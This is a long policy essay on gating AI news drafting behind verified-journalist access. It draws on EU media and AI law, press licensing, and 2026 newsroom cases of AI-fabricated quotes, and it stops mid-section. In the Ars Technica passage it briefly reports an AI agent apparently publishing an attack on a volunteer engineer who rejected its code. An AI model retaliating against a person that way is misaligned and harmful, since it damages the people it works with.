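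Suppose 1,000 people ask for a news story and ten of them run fake sites. A filter that can't distinguish those ten from the 990 honest people will, on average, stop the same share of both groups. To stop nine of the ten, it would have to stop about 891 honest people. If it stopped only one honest person in a hundred, it would miss nearly all of the fake sites.

This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also rule out Daybreak, which exists even though a defender's request to find vulnerabilities can look exactly like an attacker's. OpenAI blocks the whole class of advanced requests for unverified users and allows it for verified ones, rather than trying to infer intent from each request. A developer could do the same with news by blocking all 1,000 requests and then letting the journalists through.

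So the identical form of true and false stories doesn't by itself make a gate impossible. Who else wants the restricted thing matters more. Few people outside the security trade need to combine exploits, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states the goal that very few users should need to join Trusted Access. News-like writing is much more common. A school newsletter, a charity's report on its annual meeting and a resident's post about the car park all tell readers what happened, to whom and what somebody said about it. Most of these writers aren't journalists, and the strict version would either turn most of them away or make them all apply.

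Rewording is also a bigger problem for news than for security. A researcher can disguise a request for an exploit, but the code still has to work, and a model can often recognise what working code would do. A false story only has to be believed. The separability argument is therefore better as an argument about tradeoffs than as a proof. A developer could restrict news drafting, but this would turn away many honest writers, and dishonest ones could still easily get around the restriction.

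### Restricting volume, automation or impersonation

The best reply is to accept all this and restrict something other than the article form. A network of fake news sites is harmful mostly because of how many stories it publishes, how little human work each one takes and whose name it puts on them. Anthropic's rules on fake outlets already target conduct rather than form. A tier could limit volume, automation and impersonation in advance.

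Volume is the easiest to measure, because the developer can count requests without judging their content. Under the earlier limit of thirty drafts a day, the network of fifty fake sites would need at least 34 accounts. Daybreak's identity check would make those accounts harder to get, since each would need a different adult willing to show a passport. A state propaganda office could probably use 34 of its employees, but someone running fake sites alone for advertising money might not find enough willing people.

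This limit doesn't depend on anyone being a journalist. A housing association that sends a separate update to each of 300 buildings has as good a reason to exceed thirty drafts as a newspaper does. A developer could let any verified organisation apply for a higher limit, which would be fairer and would avoid most arguments about who counts as press. The tier would then serve verified bulk users, including newspapers, rather than journalists specifically.

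Automated publishing is harder to detect. A developer can tell whether software is sending the requests, but not whether the software publishes the answers directly or queues them for an editor. It could still use project-level permissions like OpenAI's to require approval for any project that publishes news-like text without human review. Honest publishers would have a reason to declare such projects if discovery meant losing the account, but dishonest ones would falsely claim that an editor reads everything.

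Impersonation is the closest match to Daybreak, because a newspaper owns its name and can decide who publishes under it, just as the hospital can decide who may attack its booking system. The council has no such authority over a story about its vote. A developer could keep a list of participating newspapers and decline to write "a report from" any of them unless the request came from an account that the newspaper had approved. The developer would have to allow parody, which Anthropic permits if the writer clearly discloses it, and some requests from teachers who want a mock front page for a history lesson.

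A forger could get round this by asking for a plain story and adding the masthead himself. The list also wouldn't cover invented newspapers, because nobody owns their names. The restriction would work best against requests to imitate a real outlet's house style or website, because those are hard to make without naming the outlet.

None of these restrictions would catch the invented quote in the council story, because the reporter asks for one draft, types the request herself and works for the newspaper that prints the story.

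## Who decides who is a journalist: EU declarations, state licences and press passes

After a developer identifies an account's user, someone still has to decide whether that person is a journalist. EU law mostly lets media outlets declare their own status. In China the state decides, and in 2025 the Pentagon made its press passes depend partly on whether reporters agreed to its conditions.

### What a European outlet declares

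In Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which took effect in August 2025, the European Union requires very large online platforms to let media outlets identify themselves. A platform counts as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An outlet that wants the article's protection makes five statements:

- It is a media service provider, meaning that it publishes news or other programmes professionally and takes editorial responsibility for them.
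- It complies with the Act's rules on disclosing who owns it.
- It is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, governments outside the EU, and bodies that those outside governments control or finance.
- It answers to a media regulator under rules on editorial responsibility, or it follows a widely recognised scheme of editorial standards, such as a press council's.
- It does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

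The outlet also gives its legal name and contact details, and the contact details of its regulator or press council.

The statement about AI makes this the closest thing in European law to a verified-journalist tier, because it joins a claim to be media with a promise to review AI-generated content. The benefit is very different from access to a model, though. Suppose the newspaper has made its declaration and Facebook's moderators decide that its post about the car park breaks the platform's rules. Facebook must send the newspaper its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before it hides or removes the post, but it can still remove the post after that.

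Facebook can shorten the wait in a crisis, and it doesn't have to wait at all when it acts against illegal content or to protect children. It must give the newspaper's complaints priority. If it keeps restricting the newspaper's posts without good grounds, the newspaper can demand talks and then ask for an opinion from the Media Board, which brings together the EU's national media regulators.

All of this protects work the newspaper has already published, but it doesn't give the newspaper access to a model or any other tool.

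### Ticking the boxes

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), published in February, recommend a form that requires very little proof. An outlet's staff would find it through their account on the platform, tick a box for each statement, enter the contact details, date and sign it electronically, and pass a CAPTCHA. One form should cover all the outlet's accounts.

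Staff may also upload evidence, such as a press council certificate, but the platform should not reject a declaration for lacking it. The CAPTCHA is therefore the only test every applicant must pass, and it shows only that the applicant is human.

The platform must say without undue delay whether it accepts the declaration. It may refuse only because the outlet fails to meet one of the declared conditions, not because the outlet's articles break the platform's terms. It must give reasons, and the outlet can take the dispute to mediation or an out-of-court settlement body. Each year the platform must publish how many declarations it rejected and on what grounds.

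If a platform can't tell whether an outlet answers to a regulator or follows a press council's standards, for example because the council keeps its membership list private, the platform has to ask the regulator or council. If that body confirms it and the outlet meets the other conditions, the European Commission expects the platform to accept the declaration immediately. Fact-checkers and civil society groups can report outlets they think have made a false declaration. The platform should take such a report to the regulator or press council instead of acting on it alone.

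To allow that scrutiny, the platform publishes the declarations in a machine-readable format, without the outlets' own contact details. A developer could easily download the lists and treat every outlet on them as verified. But it would learn at most that an outlet had publicly claimed to be media and that a platform had not rejected the claim, which is weak evidence that anybody there does journalism. The declaration has some value in a later dispute, because an outlet that ticked the AI box and then published unreviewed drafts has signed a false statement.

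Catching that outlet is harder. The guidelines invite outlets to name the roles of staff who review AI-generated content, but this too is optional. A press council can easily confirm that a newspaper is a member, but presumably can't tell whether an editor read a particular AI-generated article unless a reader has complained about it. The declaration is therefore better evidence of an outlet's credentials than of its editorial review.

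The Act's preamble includes freelancers among the professionals who can be media service providers. It leaves out material that users post on platforms, unless posting it is a professional activity that normally earns something in return. A freelancer with a paid newsletter can probably make a declaration, but one who only sells court reports to newspapers probably can't, because he has no publication of his own to declare. The resident with the neighbourhood blog is outside the scheme because he isn't paid for his work.

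### Why publishers resist outside certification

Before writing its guidelines, the Commission consulted the people who would have to use the form. EMMA and ENPA, the associations of European magazine and newspaper publishers, supported tick-boxes and optional evidence. They objected to any requirement that an outlet prove its status to an outsider.

Some publications are in countries without a press council, and others choose not to join one. The associations warned against making these publications buy a certificate from a third party to enjoy their rights. They also opposed any general register of the press. They argued that broadcasting has technical limits that can justify a list of broadcasters, but that anyone may start a newspaper, so an official list of newspapers would infringe press freedom.

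EMMA and ENPA objected most sharply to the role of fact-checkers. The form asks about ownership, oversight and independence, which the two associations called neutral administrative criteria. If an outside group helps decide whether a publication counts as media, its opinion of the articles may influence the decision. Some of these groups also promote their own certificates.

The Commission gave them only part of what they wanted. It kept evidence optional but encouraged platforms to work with fact-checkers. It also could not change the Act, which still requires an outlet to be subject to a regulator or follow a recognised set of standards. A newspaper that does neither cannot truthfully declare that it meets this requirement. The civil liberties organisation Liberties had asked, in its *Submission to the Targeted Consultation on Article 18(9) EMFA* (2025), that no outlet lose out because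 of gaps in its country's regulation. The Commission responded by suggesting that the Media Board encourage more self-regulation, which is little help to a newspaper that needs to make the declaration this year.

Certification is one option, and the Act's preamble names a possible scheme, the Journalism Trust Initiative. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, launched it in 2018, and the European Committee for Standardisation published the resulting standard. An outlet answers a long questionnaire about its ownership, income and editorial practices, such as how it corrects mistakes. It publishes the answers, and an independent auditor then checks whether it does what it says. The result is machine-readable, so a platform's or developer's software could look it up.

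An audit is better evidence than a ticked box because an outsider examines how the newsroom works, though the auditor does not vouch for any particular story. A small paper may find an audit more trouble than the protection is worth, and a site that opened last month has little for an auditor to examine.

In the Act's preamble, lawmakers told platforms to rely on standards like this one where relevant. The guidelines mention "standards developed by the industry" but don't name any. The publishers had asked that platforms not favour one certificate over others, and they may have been right to worry. If a big platform or developer accepted only one, that certificate would become compulsory in practice, even if no one formally required it.

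Broadcasters complained that even the simple form was slow to arrive. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, wrote in *Commission guides Big Tech through EMFA* (2026) that platforms "continue to fall short of their obligations" six months after the rules took effect. In March the EBU (2026) compared the forms and found that Meta let an outlet declare all its Facebook and Instagram accounts at once, while YouTube asked for a separate declaration for each account and TikTok asked for a Word document by email.

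The EBU's members want the protection, so it is not a neutral judge of how hard the platforms are trying. But the differences between the forms are easy to check. A regional group with forty local titles would fill in Meta's form once and YouTube's forty times. In April the Media Board (2026) was still calling on platforms to introduce the declaration "as soon as possible", and planned to bring platforms and media together in the autumn to discuss how it was working. If platforms take this long to introduce a tick-box form that the law requires, a developer's voluntary scheme with real checks could take longer.

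### The AI Act's choice between a label and a check

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers machine-written news whether or not its publisher is a journalist. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that AI was involved. Disclosure is not required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

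The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, note that lawmakers did not change this date when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for developers with systems already on the market, who had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to those systems' output. Newspapers got no extra time, though they need not label anything they generated before August.

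The European Commission (2026) explains the rule in non-binding guidelines of 20 July, using an example much like the car park one. A newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless somebody has reviewed it. A journalist tier wouldn't affect such summaries, so the AI Act covers more of what a newsroom does with a model. It doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, or a resident who posts about the council purely as a hobby.

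A person with relevant knowledge must review the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting spelling, having a review policy and using another AI system to check the text do not count. The European Commission also rules out "cursory editorial approval".

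If a model rewrites the opening paragraph of the council story after an editor has approved it, the newspaper loses the exemption unless somebody reviews the story again. The newspaper must also publish the name and contact details of the person or post with editorial responsibility.

The Commission's guidelines require attention to substance in both human review and editorial control, which is stricter than some lawyers had expected. Before the guidelines existed, the law firm Taylor Wessing described human review as a limited check that usually ends in a yes or a no, and editorial control as the more substantive of the two. It also observed that an outlet making the Media Freedom Act declaration is in effect claiming the AI Act exemption as well.

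The AI Act and Media Freedom Act rules on AI-generated text mostly agree, but they differ on text that nobody reviews. Under the AI Act, a newspaper may publish an unreviewed machine-written report if it labels it. The same newspaper could not then truthfully declare under the Media Freedom Act that it subjects all its AI-generated content to review or control. EMMA and ENPA raised a related problem with automated weather updates and live sports scores, and asked the Commission to make clear that these would not disqualify a whole newspaper. The February guidelines contain no such exception. A publisher could argue that an editor who chooses and supervises the weather feed has editorial control over it, which seems sensible but is untested.

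Article 50(4) is the more interesting of the two laws for a developer considering a journalist tier. It goes further than Anthropic's former journalism clause, which only encouraged review of most news. Fines for breaking it can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It applies equally to a newspaper and to a blogger who earns a living from his site, and doesn't require either to show a press card.

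The weakness of Article 50(4) is that a newsroom can comply just by clearly labelling an article as AI-generated, even if the article contains an invented quote that could be libellous. The rule encourages review only at newsrooms that would rather not print the label. An authority that doubts a newspaper's claim to have reviewed an article also has to ask for records, just as a developer would.

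### Where the state decides

China requires a licence to provide news online. The 2017 *Provisions for the Administration of Internet News Information Services* cover reports and commentary on politics, the economy, military affairs, diplomacy and other public matters, as well as breaking events. The requirement applies to websites, apps, blogs and public social media accounts.

In China, only established news organisations, companies they control, and bodies under the propaganda authorities can get a licence to do original reporting. Other companies can apply for permission to republish. A licensed service must employ content reviewers and an editor-in-chief, who must be a Chinese citizen and is responsible for everything the service publishes.

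On paper, China's rules combine a credential with human review and a named person who takes responsibility, as a verified-journalist tier would. But the reviewers' job includes keeping out what the government doesn't want published. Review protects readers from a model's errors only if the reviewer is free to ask whether a story is true. China's example shows that a developer cannot judge a newsroom by whether it has a review process, though it does not show that every credential leads to censorship.

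The United States does not license journalists, but the government decides which reporters may work inside its buildings. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, under Secretary Pete Hegseth, told reporters with Pentagon passes to sign an acknowledgement of new rules. The rules allowed officials to treat a reporter who solicited unauthorised information from military staff as a security risk and take away the reporter's pass.

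Most of the established press refused to sign. In October dozens of reporters, including those from the New York Times, the Associated Press and Reuters, handed in their passes. The conservative channels Fox News and Newsmax also refused, while One America News, which is further to the right, agreed. The department later announced a new press corps that included the Gateway Pundit, the Federalist and LindellTV.

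The New York Times and one of its reporters sued in December 2025, arguing that the rules violated their rights to free speech and due process. In March 2026 Paul Friedman, a federal judge in Washington, ruled in their favour and ordered the department to restore the Times reporters' passes. The department said it would appeal, and it closed the area of the building where reporters had traditionally worked.

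Fox News and the New York Times lost their passes together, so politics alone did not decide who kept one. Outlets kept their passes if they accepted a limit on asking questions. A pass had once shown that somebody covered the Pentagon for a living, but it became a reward for covering it in a certain way. A developer's condition of human review is much more innocent, but the developer could add other conditions to the same press credential.

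### The 1985 opinion against licensing

The best-known legal argument against licensing journalists comes from a dispute in Costa Rica. A 1969 law reserved paid journalism there for members of an official association, which in practice meant people with a journalism degree. A court convicted Stephen Schmidt, an American who wrote for the English-language *Tico Times*, of practising without membership. Costa Rica then asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights whether such a law was compatible with the American Convention on Human Rights.

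In its advisory opinion of November 1985 (OC-5/85), the court found that it was not. The judges started from the idea that freedom of expression belongs to listeners as well as speakers. When a state stops Schmidt from reporting, it violates both his right to speak and everyone else's right to hear what he found.

Defenders of the law compared journalism with medicine and legal practice, which most states license without controversy. The judges replied that journalism is different because it consists of seeking and passing on information, which the Convention guarantees to everybody. Forbidding someone to report the news therefore restricts their freedom of expression, whereas forbidding them to perform surgery takes away none of their Convention rights.

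The defenders also said that licensing kept standards high and protected journalists from pressure by their employers. The judges accepted those aims but said a state can pursue them without barring unlicensed people from journalism. They concluded that compulsory licensing breaches the Convention where it denies anyone the full use of the news media to express themselves or inform others.

The Convention does not bind developers, because they are not states. Even under the strict version of a tier, the resident could write and publish his own post about the car park. The opinion therefore probably does not cover a tier that a company chose for itself. If a government ordered every developer to demand a press card before drafting news, the case would look much more like Schmidt's, especially once most people wrote with such tools.

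The point about method still applies here. Limits on volume and the AI Act's choice between a label and a check both pursue the aims of a tier, and neither depends on anybody's profession. Supporters of a tier can fairly answer that the judges were thinking of one man with a typewriter and did not have to consider a person who could publish a thousand false stories a day. That is a good argument about mass production, but it doesn't justify refusing the resident his one story.

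### Four applicants

To see how these systems differ, suppose four people apply to a developer for access to its verified-journalist tier. All their documents are genuine, since forged identities are a separate problem.

The staff reporter covered the council vote. The freelancer sells court reports to three newspapers and has only a personal email address. The exiled editor fled her country after its government closed her newspaper, and now covers that country from Vilnius with a foreign grant and several anonymous contributors. The partisan site openly campaigns for one side of politics, but it employs eight reporters who check facts and correct mistakes, and no party owns it.

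All four do journalism, so an ideal scheme would admit them all. Applied to a tier, the existing systems would probably treat them like this:

| System | Staff reporter | Freelancer | Exiled editor | Partisan site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration, as in Article 18 | Yes, through her newspaper | Only if he has his own publication | Yes, if a European regulator or press council covers her site | Yes, if no party controls its editors |
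| Peer certification | Yes, if her newspaper takes part | Only if individuals can join | Possibly, after a wait | Depends on the rules and the peers |
| Employer confirmation | Yes | Only if a client vouches for him | She would be vouching for herself | Yes |
| State accreditation | Yes, if the state accepts her newspaper | Often no | Not from her home country | Depends on who is in power |

Self-declaration wrongly excludes the fewest people, mainly freelancers without a publication and outlets that no regulator or press council oversees. The exiled editor's grant need not disqualify her, because the condition requires editorial independence but doesn't bar foreign funding, though a cautious platform might ask questions. However, self-declaration also wrongly admits anyone willing to lie on a form, until somebody notices.

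This is tolerable under Article 18, because a fake newspaper that gets through gains only a warning and a day's delay before a platform removes its posts. In a tier, it would gain the drafting capability itself and could order thousands of stories before anyone complained. Wrongful exclusion also does more harm in a tier. An outlet that Facebook rejects can still post its articles, but a freelancer whom a developer rejects under the strict version loses the tool. A developer therefore can't justify borrowing the EU's form just because it works for platforms.

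Peer certification, whether by a press council or an auditor, is better at catching liars because someone looks at how the outlet behaves, but it tends to exclude new and unpopular outlets. A press council might turn away the partisan site because its members find the site embarrassing, and they could easily claim to be upholding standards. An audit against published criteria would be fairer to the site. Certification can also admit a respectable outlet that has cut its editors since it was certified, because the certificate remains valid.

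The main advantage of employer confirmation is speed. The staff reporter's editor could confirm her job in a minute, and Google already accepts a corporate email address as proof for SynthID Detector. But the method works badly for anyone without a conventional employer. The freelancer would have to ask a client to vouch for him as a favour, and he might then hesitate to criticise that client. Worse, the method admits anybody who controls an organisation. The owner of a fake newspaper can confirm his own employment, and state media can vouch for their own staff.

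State accreditation has the most serious errors because they are systematic. It excludes the people the accrediting government most wants to silence and admits that government's propagandists. The exiled editor might get a press card from Lithuania, but a developer that accepted Lithuanian cards and refused those of the government she fled would have to explain why it ranked one government above another, which is uncomfortable for a software company.

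It makes sense to accept several kinds of evidence, but a developer's error rates depend heavily on how it combines them. Suppose each of the four systems wrongly rejects 20% of real journalists and wrongly admits 10% of impostors, and that these errors are independent. If the developer requires applicants to pass only one of the four, it turns away 0.16% of real journalists but admits about 34% of impostors. If it requires them to pass all four, it admits 0.01% of impostors but turns away 59% of real journalists.

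In reality the mistakes would not be independent. The freelancer fails several checks because they were all designed for organisations, and another check of that kind would not help him. A developer would do better to give him a separate route. For example, someone could look at a year of published court reports and ask one of the newspapers whether he wrote them, though this would have to be done by hand.

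Any such scheme will still reject some real journalists, so they need a way to respond. Article 18's provisions for rejected outlets are a more useful model than its tick-box declarations. The platform gives a rejected outlet its reasons, which Daybreak does not do for people who fail its verification. The outlet can also take the dispute to someone outside the platform, and the public can see each year how many outlets the platform refused.

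## Invented quotes that passed journalists and editors

In 2026 a New York Times bureau chief, a former editor-in-chief of a leading Dutch newspaper, a reporter who specialised in AI, and staff of the Sacramento Bee published stories containing false quotes or muddled attributions. All of them would have qualified for a verified-journalist tier.

### The New York Times and Ars Technica

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority after several Conservative MPs joined his party. The story falsely quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as telling the "turncoats" to resign if they had "any shred of integrity left".

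The reporter, who runs the paper's Canada bureau, had asked an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The Times told Cyca (2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*) that the tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotes transcribed from it. The remark in the story was the tool's own summary, formatted as a transcript, and playing the video would have revealed the error. The Times requires editors to review anything produced with generative AI, but it is unclear whether any editor asked where this quote came from.

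The day after publication, a reader called Iris told the reporter on the social network Bluesky that she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the quote. The Times corrected the story on 1 May, 17 days after publication, and attributed the delay to the reporter not using Bluesky regularly. By then the quote had also run on page A7 of the printed paper, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The genuine quote that replaced it came from an April speech and was much milder. The Times added in its editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Poilievre had not called anyone a turncoat in that speech.

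Ars Technica, a technology news site, had made a similar mistake in February. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software engineer, after he rejected its code. Ars covered the dispute, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the sentences Ars quoted from Shambaugh's blog weren't in it.

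In posts quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors, said he had been working from bed with a fever when he tried to extract exact quotes with an experimental tool built on Claude. The tool failed, apparently because Shambaugh, according to Techdirt, blocks AI programs from reading his blog. Edwards then asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong and got a paraphrase of the post, which he mistook for Shambaugh's words.

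Shambaugh noticed, and Ars Technica took the story down the same day. Its editor-in-chief wrote in *Editor's Note* (2026) that the site's rules already banned unlabelled AI-generated material. Edwards lost his job before the end of the month. He said that his co-author had no part in the error. This is believable, because a co-author has little reason to doubt a colleague's quotes from a public web page, but it also means that having a second author did not prevent the error.

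### Peter Vandermeersch at Mediahuis

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and then ran the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the group's fellow for journalism and society and began a newsletter whose topics included the value of journalism in an age of AI. Fifteen of its first 53 posts contained false quotes.

Vandermeersch (2026), in *I am admitting my mistake*, said he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook and written from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. That can't be the whole explanation, because he quoted eight people from a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review, and none of them appeared in it. Emily Bell of Columbia University, one of the people he misquoted, wrote in the review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026)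 that there was nothing to paraphrase.

Nobody seems to have edited the newsletter, but some of its posts also ran in two of the group's newspapers, the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, which have since removed them. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) notes that these papers' editors had reported to Vandermeersch as chief executive only months before. Editors may be less willing to question a former boss about a suspiciously neat quote than to question a junior reporter.

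Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, found the problem when he couldn't trace quotes from the special issue. According to Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, he looked for them in the publications Vandermeersch had cited, and NRC asked the people quoted, seven of whom said they never made the statements. NRC published the story in March 2026, so the oldest of the false quotes may have stood for about five months. Vandermeersch knew for some of that time that certain quotes were wrong, and admits he should have corrected them at once.

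Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. Its chief executive said in a statement that the group had strict rules requiring human oversight, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Vandermeersch had recommended the same oversight to others and warned colleagues about the mistake he went on to make.

### The Sacramento Bee's rewriting tool

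Nobody at the Times, Ars Technica or Mediahuis seems to have compared the quote with its source before publication. The Sacramento Bee's case is more troubling for a tier that depends on review, because a review did take place there, by people who knew the subject.

The Bee belongs to McClatchy, a chain of about 30 American newspapers. McClatchy's "content scaling agent" turns a reporter's finished story into versions for other audiences. A story about changes in a school district, for example, might become one aimed at parents. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* reports that the tool runs on Anthropic's Claude. A reporter explained in CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) that the tool is supposed to use only the story staff give it. McClatchy told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

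In April 2026 the Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who had written the original story reviewed the new version before publication, as McClatchy requires, and missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). After somebody noticed, the Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

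Greg Farmer, McClatchy's head of local news, gave a different account. He said the reviewers had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it shortly after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even on his account, a reader could have attributed an allegation to the wrong woman, and the people best placed to notice this had approved the text.

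The tool could have made this error without inventing anything, by combining two women's accounts from the original story. Limiting a model to one trusted source makes invention less likely, but it offers little protection against this kind of error.

The reviewers may also have been reluctant. More than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists were withholding their bylines from the tool's articles, and their union complained that managers had pressed reporters into checking those articles. In its policy on the Miami Herald's site, the McClatchy chain promises that editors review summaries before publication, but it does not say how much time they get.

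Another McClatchy paper, the Idaho Statesman, ran an AI-compiled list that damaged a local brewery. The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back* found that the paper's own reporters had covered the brewery's news accurately. A search of the archive could therefore have prevented the error. Afterwards the brewery's sales fell by 20% to 50%, depending on the month, and people kept calling to ask whether it was still open. In September 2026 McClatchy laid off many of the people most likely to remember what the Statesman had printed, cutting ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

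### The errors came in through search and summaries

None of these journalists needed the ability that a tier would restrict. The Times reporter was searching, Vandermeersch was summarising, and Edwards was trying to copy out quotes. The Bee was converting a finished story, which is at most a borderline case of drafting. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an error got through when the Daily Beast had AI write 150-word news summaries.

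If a developer restricted only drafting, all these uses would remain available on ordinary accounts, with no review required. A reporter could write the council story herself and still copy the fake "betrayal of the high street" quote from a summary of the meeting. Because she wrote the draft, a tier that required review only of machine-written drafts would not catch the quote.

A developer could extend the condition to searching and summarising, but newspapers would then have to keep records of nearly everything their staff do with a model. A simpler condition would have the newspaper promise that somebody checks every direct quote against its source, whichever tool it came through. Mediahuis already had a similar rule requiring direct quotes to match the words actually spoken, but it did not stop Vandermeersch.

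### What it takes to catch a false detail

A copy edit checks a draft's language and internal consistency, so it catches errors that show on the page. The Bee's tool also mixed up days of the week in its evening roundups, which an editor can fix with a calendar. An editor can also see that a 7–4 vote is impossible on a council of nine. But an invented quote usually agrees with everything around it, so catching it requires information from outside the draft.

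| False detail | What would catch it | Would a copy edit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong day of the week in a roundup | A calendar | Usually |
| Invented quote in the car park story | The reporter's notes and recording | No |
| Mixed-up accounts of several accusers | The original story and the reporters' notes | Only if the sentence reads oddly |
| Outdated or wrong claim about a brewery | The newspaper's archive, or a call to the brewery | No |
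| Poilievre's supposed speech | The video of the speech | No |
| Shambaugh's supposed blog post | The blog | No |
| Bell's supposed remark | The publication cited, then a call to Bell | No |

Comparing a quote with supplied notes is the easiest of these checks because the reviewer knows where to look, but it works only if she has the notes. An editor who receives the car park story without the recording can judge only whether the quote sounds like the opposition leader, and models are good at imitating how a person speaks.

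Searching public records is harder, mainly because the reviewer may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Iris couldn't find Poilievre's line in his March speeches, but he might have said it in an interview that nobody put online. Bell searched at length for a remark attributed to her, that the next frontier was "not immersive technology, but immersive understanding", and could say only that she had never said it as far as she could tell. If even the speaker can't be certain, an editor on deadline can't prove that a quote was never said.

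Editors can avoid publishing invented quotes by requiring the writer to produce the source. Anyone can watch a video to check whether Poilievre says the words in it, which is easier than finding out whether he ever said them. If the writer has no video, transcript or notes, the editor doesn't run the quote.

Calling the person quoted is the last resort, but sometimes it is the only way to check a quote, for instance when a freelancer files an interview without a recording. NRC's calls settled the Vandermeersch case. But a recording is better evidence than a denial, because a politician may deny a genuine remark that has become embarrassing. In the Bee's case, nobody outside the original reporting team could have called the women, because they were anonymous.

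Editors should also be suspicious of convenient quotes. Vandermeersch wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes", and the false Poilievre line is livelier than the real one. But many genuine quotes are lively too, because reporters choose them for that reason.

### How often models add unsupported details

The best evidence on quotes comes from BBC research published in February 2025. Around the end of 2024, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them 100 questions about the news, and had its journalists assess the answers. The journalists found that 13% of the quotes attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or were not in the article. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors.

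Later in 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, in 20%.

These tests resemble what the Times reporter did more than what the council reporter would do, because the assistants had to find their own material. Models should invent less when they are given the notes. Vectara, which sells AI search tools, tests something closer to that by asking models to summarize a document using only what it contains. In late 2025 it switched to a harder set of about 7,700 articles. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, added something unsupported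 to more than 10% of their summaries of those articles. Another model scores the summaries, so some of those verdicts are probably wrong, and an unsupported detail can be as trivial as a first name.

All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may well invent less, but Bell wrote in March 2026 that the citation problem her colleagues at Columbia had measured a year earlier was not improving.

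An older case of machine drafting with human editors comes from the technology site CNET, though the model it used is now outdated. Starting in November 2022, CNET published 77 short financial explainers drafted by its own AI tool. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After errors were found in one story, CNET audited them all and issued corrections on 41, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, so more than half had passed an editor with mistakes in them. A small number needed substantial correction, and others had faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but there is no reason to think that editors have become better at noticing them.

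### Why careful people miss them

One reason is that people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many images without a target, they gave up searching sooner.

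If reading drafts works the same way, better models will make reviewers worse at catching invented quotes. Editors keep checking when every second draft contains one, but come to see checking as a waste of time when only one draft in fifty does. Published errors could still fall, but by less than the improvement in the model would suggest.

The other reason is misplaced trust in automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

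Experience helped, though not nearly enough. The comparison between radiologists and editors is imperfect, because an editor can always ask for the recording, whereas a radiologist has only the image. But the newsroom cases fit the pattern fairly well. Edwards covered AI for a living, and the reviewers at the Bee had done the original reporting.

The Bee's reporters may also have been too familiar with the material. Someone who already knows what each accuser said can easily misread a slightly inaccurate sentence as the correct version. CJR offers a simpler explanation, that McClatchy had added work for people who were already busy. Both could be true, but a newsroom would address familiarity by choosing another reviewer and overwork by giving the same reviewer more time.

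### Two reviewers, an illustrative calculation

The obvious response is to add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the second person really checks.

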